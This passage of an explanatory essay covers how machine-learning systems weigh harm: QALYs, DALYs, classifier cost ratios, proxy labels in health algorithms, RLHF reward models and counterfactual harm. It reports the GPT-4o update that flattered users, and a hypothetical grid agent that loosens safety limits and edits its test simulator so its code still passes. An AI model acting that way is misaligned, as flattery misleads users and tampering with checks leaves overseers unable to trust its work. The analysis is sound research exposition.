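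NICE has adopted a newer version, and the change could affect which medicines seem worthwhile. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) warns that it could restrict access to medicines that improve life without prolonging it. Lamb writes for the drug industry's trade body, whose members have a financial interest in the result, but a new value set can indeed shrink a medicine's measured benefit. Suppose the old set scores a patient's health at 0.40 before treatment and 0.80 after it, while the new one gives 0.60 and 0.85. The measured benefit falls from 0.40 to 0.25, although the treatment helps the patient just as much.

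QALYs also leave out who receives the benefit. One person who gains a year of full health counts the same as 365 people who gain a day each. A patient's score doesn't include their lost income or the burden on a relative who gives up work to look after them.

### Disability-adjusted life years

International health statistics more often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which measures health lost rather than health gained. It is the sum of two parts:

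DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with a condition × its disability weight

The disability weight used in DALYs runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death, the reverse of a QALY score. If someone lives ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 and then dies 25 years before a standard life expectancy, the total is (10 × 0.2) + 25 = 27 DALYs.

The standard life expectancy is the same for everyone of a given age, so that a death doesn't count for less in a poor country where people tend to die younger. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of DALY figures, get their disability weights by describing two imaginary people and asking members of the public which one is healthier. Earlier versions of the DALY gave more weight to years in young adulthood than to years in childhood or old age, but the study later dropped this weighting.

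A disability weight describes loss of health, so it does not depend on a person's surroundings. A wheelchair user in a city with ramps and lifts gets the same disability weight as one who cannot leave a third-floor flat. A developer who used these weights to measure what Varshney calls "loss of quality of life" would miss most of the difference between them.

### A cost ratio for pneumonia

With QALYs, a hospital could calculate how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm for its pneumonia classifier, instead of assuming a ratio. For illustration, if a missed case adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death for a patient who would otherwise have 20 QALYs left, the expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1 QALY. If a false alarm leads to a week of unnecessary treatment that lowers the patient's health score by 0.05, the loss is 0.05/52, or about 0.001 QALY. The ratio is then about 1,000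 to 1.

For a patient with 5 QALYs left, the same missed case costs 0.25 QALY, and the ratio falls to about 260 to 1. Elkan's formula then gives the threshold for treatment:

| | Missed case | False alarm | Ratio | Treat above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 QALYs left | 1 QALY | 0.001 QALY | 1,040 to 1 | 0.10% |
| 5 QALYs left | 0.25 QALY | 0.001 QALY | 260 to 1 | 0.38% |
| Fixed value per life, any age | $710,000 | $710 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.10% |

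The last row uses the value of a statistical life, $14.2 million. Five per cent of that is $710,000, which is compared with the assumed $710 that patients would pay to avoid an unnecessary week of treatment. If two patients each have a 0.2% probability of pneumonia, a hospital using a fixed value per life would treat both. If it used QALYs instead, it would treat the patient with 20 QALYs left and send the other home. The hospital has to make an ethical choice between preventing deaths and saving healthy years, which medical facts can't settle.

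Age matters less if missing pneumonia is more dangerous for a frail patient, as it may be. If it added 20 percentage points to the risk of death instead of 5, the patient with 5 QALYs left would also lose 1 QALY. Discounting, which health economists often use to give less weight to later benefits, also narrows the gap. At 3.5% a year, 20 future years of full health are worth about 14, and the first ratio falls from 1,040 to about 740.

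Small changes to the assumed harm of a false alarm have a larger effect. Suppose the unnecessary treatment also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the patient, perhaps through an allergic reaction. For someone with 20 QALYs left, this adds an expected loss of 0.002 QALY, twice the loss from the week's discomfort, and the ratio drops to about 340 to 1. If the unnecessary antibiotics also help resistant bacteria spread, some of the harm falls on people who never had an X-ray, and none of these ratios includes it.

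None of these changes would affect the hospital's earlier choice of model B over model A, because every ratio here is well above 40 to 1. The exact ratio matters more when the hospital decides whether to treat someone with a 0.2% probability of illness.

### The objection from disability and age

The same arithmetic gives disabled patients less protection. Suppose two patients would each live another 20 years, one in full health and the other with a disability scored at 0.7. The disabled patient has 14 QALYs left, so a missed pneumonia counts as a loss of 0.7 QALY. The ratio is then about 730 to 1, which raises the threshold from 0.10% to 0.14%. If each patient had a 0.12% probability of pneumonia, the hospital would treat the first and send the disabled patient home, although both may want to live just as much.

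Two former members of Congress from opposite parties make this objection in Roll Call's *Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities* (2026). They point to a 2019 report by the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, which warned that disabled people in countries that use QALYs have lost access to care. They also doubt that anyone can judge the quality of life of a person with Down syndrome. Research on other conditions partly supports this doubt, since patients often rate their own health higher than members of the public do when they imagine having the condition.

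The philosopher John Harris made a related argument in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). He argued that a disabled person has already been unlucky once, and that a health service that maximises QALYs adds a second misfortune by giving that person lower priority for life-saving treatment. In *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* (1995), Singer, McKie and colleagues replied that people who did not know whether they would become disabled would choose to maximise QALYs, because this would give them the best prospects. But someone might reasonably accept slightly worse prospects in return for a guarantee of equal treatment.

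Defenders also reply that QALYs measure the benefit of a treatment rather than the worth of a person. Someone with a low score can gain more from a treatment that improves health, since moving from 0.4 to 0.8 is worth four times as much as moving from 0.8 to 0.9. This is a good answer for pain relief or a hip replacement, but not for the disabled patient with pneumonia, whose treatment saves their life without changing their disability.

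One solution is to give every added year of life the same value, whatever the patient's disability. Both patients in the example would then have the same threshold. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US organisation that assesses drug prices, reports such a measure alongside QALYs. But the measure gives a treatment that adds a healthy year the same score as one that adds a year with severe side effects.

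Counting years of life still gives less weight to older patients, because they have fewer years left. Supporters argue that a rule favouring the young can treat people equally over their whole lives, since nearly everyone hopes to be both young and old. They add that older people have already had years that a young person who dies will never have. Critics answer that a 75-year-old may value the next five years as much as anyone does. Giving every life the same value fits this view, but it also counts a death one week early the same as a death fifty years early.

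The objection has had legal effects in the United States. The former lawmakers note that in 2010 Congress barred Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using QALYs and similar measures in coverage and reimbursement decisions. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the ban to other federal programmes, but it had not become law when the former lawmakers wrote in January 2026. A hospital that based treatment thresholds on QALYs might also face claims under disability discrimination laws, even if no developer intended to disadvantage anyone.

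### The price of a QALY

Britain's NICE, by contrast, uses QALYs openly, though it gives extra weight to those gained by patients with severe conditions. In April 2026, its normal limit on what a medicine can cost for each QALY it adds rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. NICE (2026) expects to approve three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year as a result.

The government set the new range, partly to avoid US tariffs, according to Edwards (2026) in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision*. She objects that the money will come out of other care. She cites a York University estimate that £3 billion spent on prevention could produce 618,000 QALYs, or under £5,000 each.

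A price per QALY lets developers add money and health together, but it also makes a classifier's behaviour depend on that price. Suppose pneumonia treatment costs the health service £100 whether or not the patient needs it, and unnecessary treatment also loses the patient 0.001 QALY. For a patient with 20 QALYs left, a missed case is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm at £25,000 per QALY, the middle of the old range, and about 230 times as bad at £30,000, the middle of the new one. A trade negotiation that raises the price could therefore slightly lower the classifier's threshold for recommending treatment, even if pneumonia and its treatment stay the same.

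### Harms without a number

By contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in its January 2026 analysis of a rule on gas turbines that it would no longer give dollar values to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (EPA, 2026). It argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially because the effects of pollution are harder to estimate where the air is already fairly clean. It also criticised its own practice of assigning an average benefit to each ton of pollution cut, since the harm from a ton depends on where people live and how the air moves.

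The analysis still lists premature death, asthma attacks and hospital admissions among the effects of these pollutants, but it puts a dollar value only on what companies pay or save. At a discount rate of 3%, the net saving is $34 million to $87 million over eight years. The agency had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million for a stricter version of the rule proposed in 2024, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

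An EPA spokesperson said in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) that leaving out a dollar value does not mean ignoring people's health. The agency also said it would return to dollar values once its models met "rigorous" standards. The legal scholar Richard Revesz, interviewed in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), countered that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when the costs have one. By August, the agency had taken the same approach in several more rules and had left the effects of other pollutants without a dollar value, according to Mother Jones' opinion piece *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026).

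Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had reported uncertainty for decades. It gave probability ranges for the number of deaths and the value placed on them. When two major studies produced different estimates of how deadly fine particles are, it reported both results and warned readers not to average them. Hubbell and Krupnick add that the cost estimates are also uncertain, yet the agency still publishes them. Hubbell is defending his own work, since he once led the team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits, but the point about costs is hard to rebut.

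The dispute matters for cost matrices because an algorithm can't informally consider a harm that has no number. If developers leave side effects out of the pneumonia table because the evidence is uncertain, they are in effect counting them as zero. The agency is right that a single figure can look more certain than it is. Developers can deal with this by calculating the threshold for a low, a middle and a high estimate, and by telling doctors which patients' treatment depends on the estimate used.

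### Asking people to compare classifiers

Official figures may not exist for the errors a developer cares about, and the people affected may disagree with the figures that do exist. Metric elicitation uses people's choices to infer how heavily to weigh each kind of error. An interviewer shows someone the results of two classifiers and asks which they would rather use. The answers reveal how many times worse the person considers one kind of error than another, a ratio they may never have put into words.

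Suppose a doctor considers three classifiers for the same 1,000 patients:

| | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 2 | 100 |
| Classifier Q | 1 | 300 |
| Classifier R | 0 | 800 |

If the doctor prefers Q to P, she accepts 200 extra false alarms to avoid one missed case, so her ratio is above 200 to 1. If she also prefers Q to R, she rejects 500 extra false alarms for the same benefit, so her ratio is below 500 to 1. The next question could be about 350 extra false alarms. If each answer halves the remaining range, ten answers shrink it by a factor of about 1,000.

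*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm with mathematical guarantees. Each cost ratio has a best achievable classifier, which applies the matching threshold to the true probabilities. When these classifiers are ordered by threshold, the doctor's satisfaction rises to a peak and then falls. The algorithm searches for the peak by repeatedly discarding part of the range, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. It can also tolerate some mistaken answers when two classifiers are almost equally good.

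The guarantees assume that the doctor has a stable ratio. But her answers may depend on whether the interviewer describes "one missed case" or "999 patients handled safely". She may also give one ratio when comparing classifiers for a whole hospital and another when asked how likely pneumonia must be before she would treat the patient in front of her. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, built a web interface to try the method with real users, but such studies remain much rarer than mathematical results.

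Counts of missed cases and false alarms can also hide differences that people care about. An interviewer who shows a doctor only these two counts for each classifier cannot learn whether she thinks missing pneumonia in a child is worse than missing it in an adult. Olteanu, Talamadupula and Varshney (2017) asked people to judge systems for detecting hate speech in *The Limits of Abstract Evaluation Metrics*. Even when the systems had the same precision (the share of flagged posts that were really hate speech), people's views of how well the systems worked varied with the kind of mistake and with the person judging.

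Comparing classifiers is easier than answering a standard gamble, and it doesn't require anyone to put a price on life. But it shows only what the person making the comparison prefers. A hospital manager worried about crowded wards might choose P over Q, which implies a ratio below 200 to 1, and the algorithm would recover that ratio. Patients' choices might imply a very different ratio, so the hospital still has to decide whom to ask.

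### Learning costs from accident records

Machines that act in the physical world can have too many possible outcomes to ask people about each one. With surgical robots, for example, what goes wrong can depend on the surgeon's actions, the patient's medical history and the movement of organs. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore turned to accident reports that manufacturers and hospitals had sent to the US Food and Drug Administration.

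Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed these reports in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* and found 10,624 events between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Some malfunctions were dangerous in themselves, such as burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient. Others forced surgeons to restart the robot, switch to ordinary surgery or postpone the operation.

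These responses belong in a cost matrix too. A robot that stops whenever it detects a possible fault may prevent an injury, but it also leaves the patient under anaesthetic for longer. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that past data can help estimate the costs of both such precautions and accidents. Developers could then concentrate on situations where a failure does serious harm.

The records show what happened, but not how bad each outcome was compared with the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer assigns a loss of 20 QALYs to each death, 0.5 to each injury and 0.001 to each malfunction. Deaths then make up 1.4% of the reports but about 80% of the total harm. Malfunctions make up three-quarters of the reports but only about 0.2% of the harm. If each injury were assigned 5 QALYs instead, injuries would account for more than twice as much harm as deaths. Someone still has to choose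 these values, using one of the methods above.

The counts are also uncertain. Hospitals don't report every problem, and they are probably more likely to report a death than a malfunction that a surgeon quickly corrected. This would make malfunctions look more dangerous than they are. Some patients who died during robotic surgery were very ill and might have died in an ordinary operation, so the robot didn't necessarily cause every reported death.

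## Labels and ratings used in place of harm

Accident reports are incomplete, but they describe injuries and deaths. Developers often train instead on a proxy, a quantity that is easier to obtain but only related to harm, such as a hospital bill or a stranger's rating. If the proxy is poor, a better loss function won't help much, because the loss compares predictions with the labels developers supply.

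### Health spending in place of health

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the US each year.

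The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred anyone above the 55th to their own doctor, who decided whether the programme would benefit them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically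 selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. The gap came from its label, each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its spending forecasts were well calibrated for both groups. At the median score, spending in the following year was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on possible reasons, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

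Suppose two groups are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 and the other $8,199. If a model's inputs let it tell the groups apart, it minimizes squared loss by predicting exactly those amounts, and more data will only bring its predictions closer to them. Using pinball loss could raise both predictions, but the model would still be predicting spending rather than illness.

### What changed with the label

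Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models the same way but on different labels: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
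|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who checked only predictive performance would have had little reason to suspect that the choice of label almost doubled the share of Black patients.

Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. That difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

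The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and spending, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

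The researchers later offered other organisations free help removing bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. Other researchers have looked for ways to find a bad label earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased of the same three labels from 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through tools that support patient care decisions. It also required hospitals to look for tools that use characteristics such as race as inputs, a search that would have missed this algorithm.

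The number of chronic conditions is a better label, but it is still a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. The sickest patients are also not necessarily the ones who would benefit most from a nurse's attention. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume they are because estimating the benefit to each patient is much harder.

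### When the label is death

These problems don't disappear even if the label is death, which is easy to record and undoubtedly a harm. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the 1990s that shows why. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the models learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

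The pattern in the data was real, but asthma had not made pneumonia less dangerous. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

A model can predict accurately and still give dangerous advice. In a hypothetical example, 5% of asthmatic patients died after intensive care and 10% of other patients died after ordinary hospital care. The prediction with the lowest log loss for an asthmatic patient is then 5%, and it stays well calibrated as long as hospitals keep treating these patients the same way. Suppose a hospital then uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. If 25% of asthmatic patients die without hospital care, following the model's advice makes them five times as likely to die.

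Changing the cost ratio would not correct this. Asthmatic patients have the lower score, so any threshold low enough to admit them would admit everyone else too. If the hospital retrained the model on what happened after it began sending asthmatic patients home, the new model would probably learn that they were in danger, but only because some of them had died. Before sending someone home, a doctor needs to know their risk without hospital care, and the old records rarely include outcomes for untreated patients.

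A neural network was the most accurate model in the original project, with an area under the curve of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected the mistake about asthma, but the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was about as accurate and graphed each factor's effect, so doctors could find and edit the asthma effect. This safeguard works only if a doctor recognises the pattern as misleading. Asthma was an easy case because every doctor knows it is dangerous with pneumonia.

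*The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends drawing up a causal model of how factors such as ethnicity, access to care, health and spending affect one another. For pneumonia, such a model would include the path from asthma to intensive care to survival. Data alone usually can't show which model is right, so developers also need experiments and expert knowledge.

### Predicting the next word

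Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. (Strictly, they predict tokens, which can be parts of words.) The loss for each word is the log loss from earlier:

−log P(next word | the words before it)

For a given predicted probability, the loss is the same whether the correct word is the colour of a curtain or the dose of a drug. The label is whatever somebody wrote, so when a forum post recommends a dangerous dose, the loss is lowest for a model that predicts that dose with certainty. The formula does not depend on what happens to a person who acts on the answer.

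The loss can still help with safety. A model that predicts medical text well has probably learned a lot about which doses are dangerous, and developers can use that knowledge later. They can try to separate prediction from decision, as with the X-ray classifier. But a chatbot's answers reach the user without a threshold or a doctor in between, so developers have to train it further to prefer some answers to others.

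### Ratings that record which answer won

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use their choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual loss for the reward model is the pairwise logistic loss:

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

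Here x is the question, y₊ the answer the rater chose, y₋ the one they rejected, and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that the rater prefers y₊. If y₊ scores 2 points more than y₋, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the loss is 2.13.

Suppose a rater compares two pairs of answers. In one pair, the rejected answer has a clumsy sentence. In the other, it recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, which could kill someone. The data record only which answer the rater preferred in each pair, so if the model's scores differ by the same amount in both pairs, the loss is the same.

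The scores can still end up further apart for one pair than for the other, because raters disagree. If a share q of raters prefer the first answer, the expected loss is lowest when σ of the score difference equals q, which makes the difference log(q/(1 − q)). If 99% of raters prefer the answer without a glaring spelling mistake, but only 60% prefer the safe dose to the dangerous one because most don't know the right dose, the best difference is 4.6 points for the spelling mistake and 0.4 for the overdose. The difference measures how much raters agree, which may have little to do with how much damage the worse answer would do.

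For *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked raters which of two answers was better and by how much. When the preference was strong, the loss required a larger difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. They also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. These methods bring severity into the loss, but they still depend on raters who can recognise a dangerous answer.

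Ratings can reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

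Even a reward model that closely matches people's choices may not train a good chatbot. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models. Developers normally judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Like accuracy for a classifier, this counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues tried versions of this measure that leave out mistakes unlikely to affect training. These usually predicted each language model's improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The researchers had no direct measure of the truth, so they used another reward model in its place.

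### Theorems about bad proxies

Patients and doctors can often notice a bad prediction and ignore it. A system that acts on its own to maximize a score may find situations in which the score is badly wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that manages an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for having few power cuts and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Its reward rises, and so does the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

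The designer could forbid both tricks, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. Their main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information a safe reward must contain about what the designer wants:

information in bits ≥ (1/a) × D

a is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the situations it might be in. D is the gap between an acceptable result and the much worse result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The required information grows when a is small, because each outcome is then hard to reach and the designer has to identify many safe ones in case some are impossible.

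Whether this limit is reachable depends on D and a. If an acceptable result has a value of 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary goal has a value close to 0.001 and a is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the reward needs at least 4 million bits. That is only half a megabyte, but one comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so it would take at least 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to describe millions or billions of them. For a classifier whose advice leads to one of two common outcomes, however, a is close to 1 and the limit is only a few bits.

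The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its surroundings, and the reward depends only on outcomes. The agent knows its surroundings and finds the policy with the highest expected reward. The true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is terrible reveals nothing about how bad another would be. This last assumption is hard to accept because people often generalise from one disaster to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which all outcomes within a group have the same value, but the groups are still independent. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

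They also prove that a poor reward can be useful if the agent does not optimise it too hard. However few bits the designer can supply, some reward, optimised to some limited degree, does better on average than a policy chosen in ignorance, provided that some of the best such policies differ in how well they turn out. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by keeping a language model close to its original version. The theorem doesn't determine how much optimisation is safe. Updating the reward as people see what the agent does may also help, but the main theorem does not cover that case.

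Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider a different question. They suppose that training guarantees a close match between the agent's values and human ones, and ask whether a disaster is still possible. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches:

| Where the trains go | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
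| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are right in three of the four cases, but a powerful agent will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that a single wrong value is enough to make the worst outcome possible when people consider no state of the world perfect. With 20 switches there are more than a million combinations, so training would have to guarantee an error rate below one in a million. The requirement is looser if people consider several states perfect, because the worst outcome is then possible only if the agent's values are also wrong about all of those states.

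When states vary continuously, a limit on the average loss cannot rule out disaster, however small the limit. An agent's values could match human values except for a narrow spike at the worst possible state, which the agent would then value most. The spike covers so few states that it hardly affects the average loss, but an agent able to search for it could still bring about the worst state.

Cross and colleagues also show that knowing everything people care about may not be enough. A restaurant's agent has the same goals as its owners, serving meals and satisfying customers, but weights them differently than the owners do. It may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. A cost matrix that lists the right harms but gives them the wrong weights could fail similarly.

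These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist but don't give the probability that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say their spike is not a particularly natural function, and they expect most natural proxies under a strict guarantee to serve people well. The disasters also occur only in the limit as the agent's power to optimise grows without bound.

### Errors that do little damage, or help

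Shang and colleagues look at what happens during training, before any such limit. In policy gradient, the usual method for training language models on rewards, the push towards an answer depends on how likely the model already is to give it. In their simplest case, the rate at which training raises an answer's score inside the model is

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer y, r(y) its reward and V the average reward of the model's answers.

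Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.20, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The expected reward, V, is then −0.62. The push towards the best answer is 0.016, and the push towards the mediocre one is 0.284, over 17 times as strong. The model can get stuck giving the mediocre answer for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the error helps, because training then pushes slightly away from that answer and moves towards the best one much sooner.

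Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following just one sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only complete success could teach it both. In other cases, partial credit worked better.

Other errors barely affect training because they concern answers that the model hardly ever gives. Correct rewards for such answers also have little effect. Within the range of rewards that Shang and colleagues consider, a heavy penalty for a lethal answer that the model gives once in a million attempts would do little to make it rarer. They call an error harmful if it slows or reverses the rise in the true reward, so an error can be harmless in their sense even if the answer it concerns would kill someone.

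Their proofs assume a simplified model, a single question and exact calculations of how each change affects the average reward. The guarantee about rare answers also weakens with longer training, because it covers only answers below a certain probability, and that threshold shrinks exponentially as training continues. This helps to reconcile the guarantee with Cross and colleagues' spike. Short training may never reach a rare answer with a mistaken high reward, but an agent with unlimited power to optimise would eventually find it.

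## Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

The pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because intensive care saved them, and their records could not show what would have happened without it. It is hard to tell whether a treatment harmed someone for the same reason. If a patient takes a drug and dies, the drug may have killed someone who would otherwise have recovered, or it may have failed to save someone who was already dying. An ordinary cost matrix gives both deaths the same cost because it depends only on the action and the actual outcome.

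The most common philosophical definition of harm does separate the two. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula that a machine could use when choosing between actions. The paper also has to deal with several cases in which the account seems to give the wrong answer.

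### Golf clubs, thieves and bystanders

Suppose Alice could give Bob a set of golf clubs but decides not to. Bob would have been better off with them, so the account implies that she harmed him, although most people would say that she only failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues answer that a claim about harm needs a stated default action to compare with. If the default is that Alice keeps her clubs, she has not harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and her refusal harms him.

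Another difficulty, called pre-emption, arises if Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so under the simple comparison, Alice did him no harm. Richens and colleagues instead compare the theft with an imaginary world in which Alice does not steal and Eve still behaves as she actually did, leaving Bob alone. Bob keeps his clubs in that world, so Alice harmed him.

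Holding Eve's behaviour fixed does not always give a sensible answer. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing $2. In a different story, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice is too far away to rescue him, so she shoots him to give him a painless death. Both stories have the same causal structure, since a smaller loss prevents a larger one. Yet most people would say that the theft harmed Bob and that the shot, on balance, did not. Richens and colleagues get both answers by holding Eve's behaviour fixed for the theft and letting it vary for the shooting. They argue that these are different kinds of harm and that people must say which one they are asking about. This may be true of how we talk, but somebody then has to tell the machine which kind to avoid in each situation.

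The choice of default can matter just as much in medicine. Suppose a patient dies without treatment. If a doctor failed to give treatment that guidelines required, the natural default is treatment, and the doctor may have caused harm. If a passer-by with no duty of care did nothing, the natural default is no treatment, so the passer-by caused no harm. A database that records only the patient, the lack of treatment and the death would not distinguish these cases.

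Some philosophers avoid the comparison by defining harm as causing a bad state, such as pain, disability or death. Richens and colleagues object that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state. They add that even showing that an action caused a death usually requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened.

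### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

To work out who would have lived without treatment, Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered by themselves and patients who would not. Among 100 patients, the results are then:

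| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |

Twenty patients die under either treatment. Treatment 2 saves ten more people from the disease than treatment 1 does, but it also kills ten who would have lived without treatment. Richens and colleagues claim that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it causes no such deaths, though they cite no survey of doctors.

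Their formula for the harm of an action a, in a case x with the outcome y, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

Here ā is the default action and U is the utility, a score for how well things go for the person affected. The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Because the formula takes the larger of zero and the difference in utility, it counts harm only for outcomes in which the person would have been better off. A matching formula for benefit counts the outcomes in which they would have been worse off.

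Let survival have a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, with no treatment as the default. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of recovering without it, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients given treatment 2 die, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would certainly have died anyway, so the expected harm of treatment 1 is zero.

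Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility exceeds that of the default by its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This difference is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit.

### A penalty for harm

To make a system more reluctant to cause harm, Richens and colleagues replace the utility U with a harm-penalised utility:

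V = U − λh

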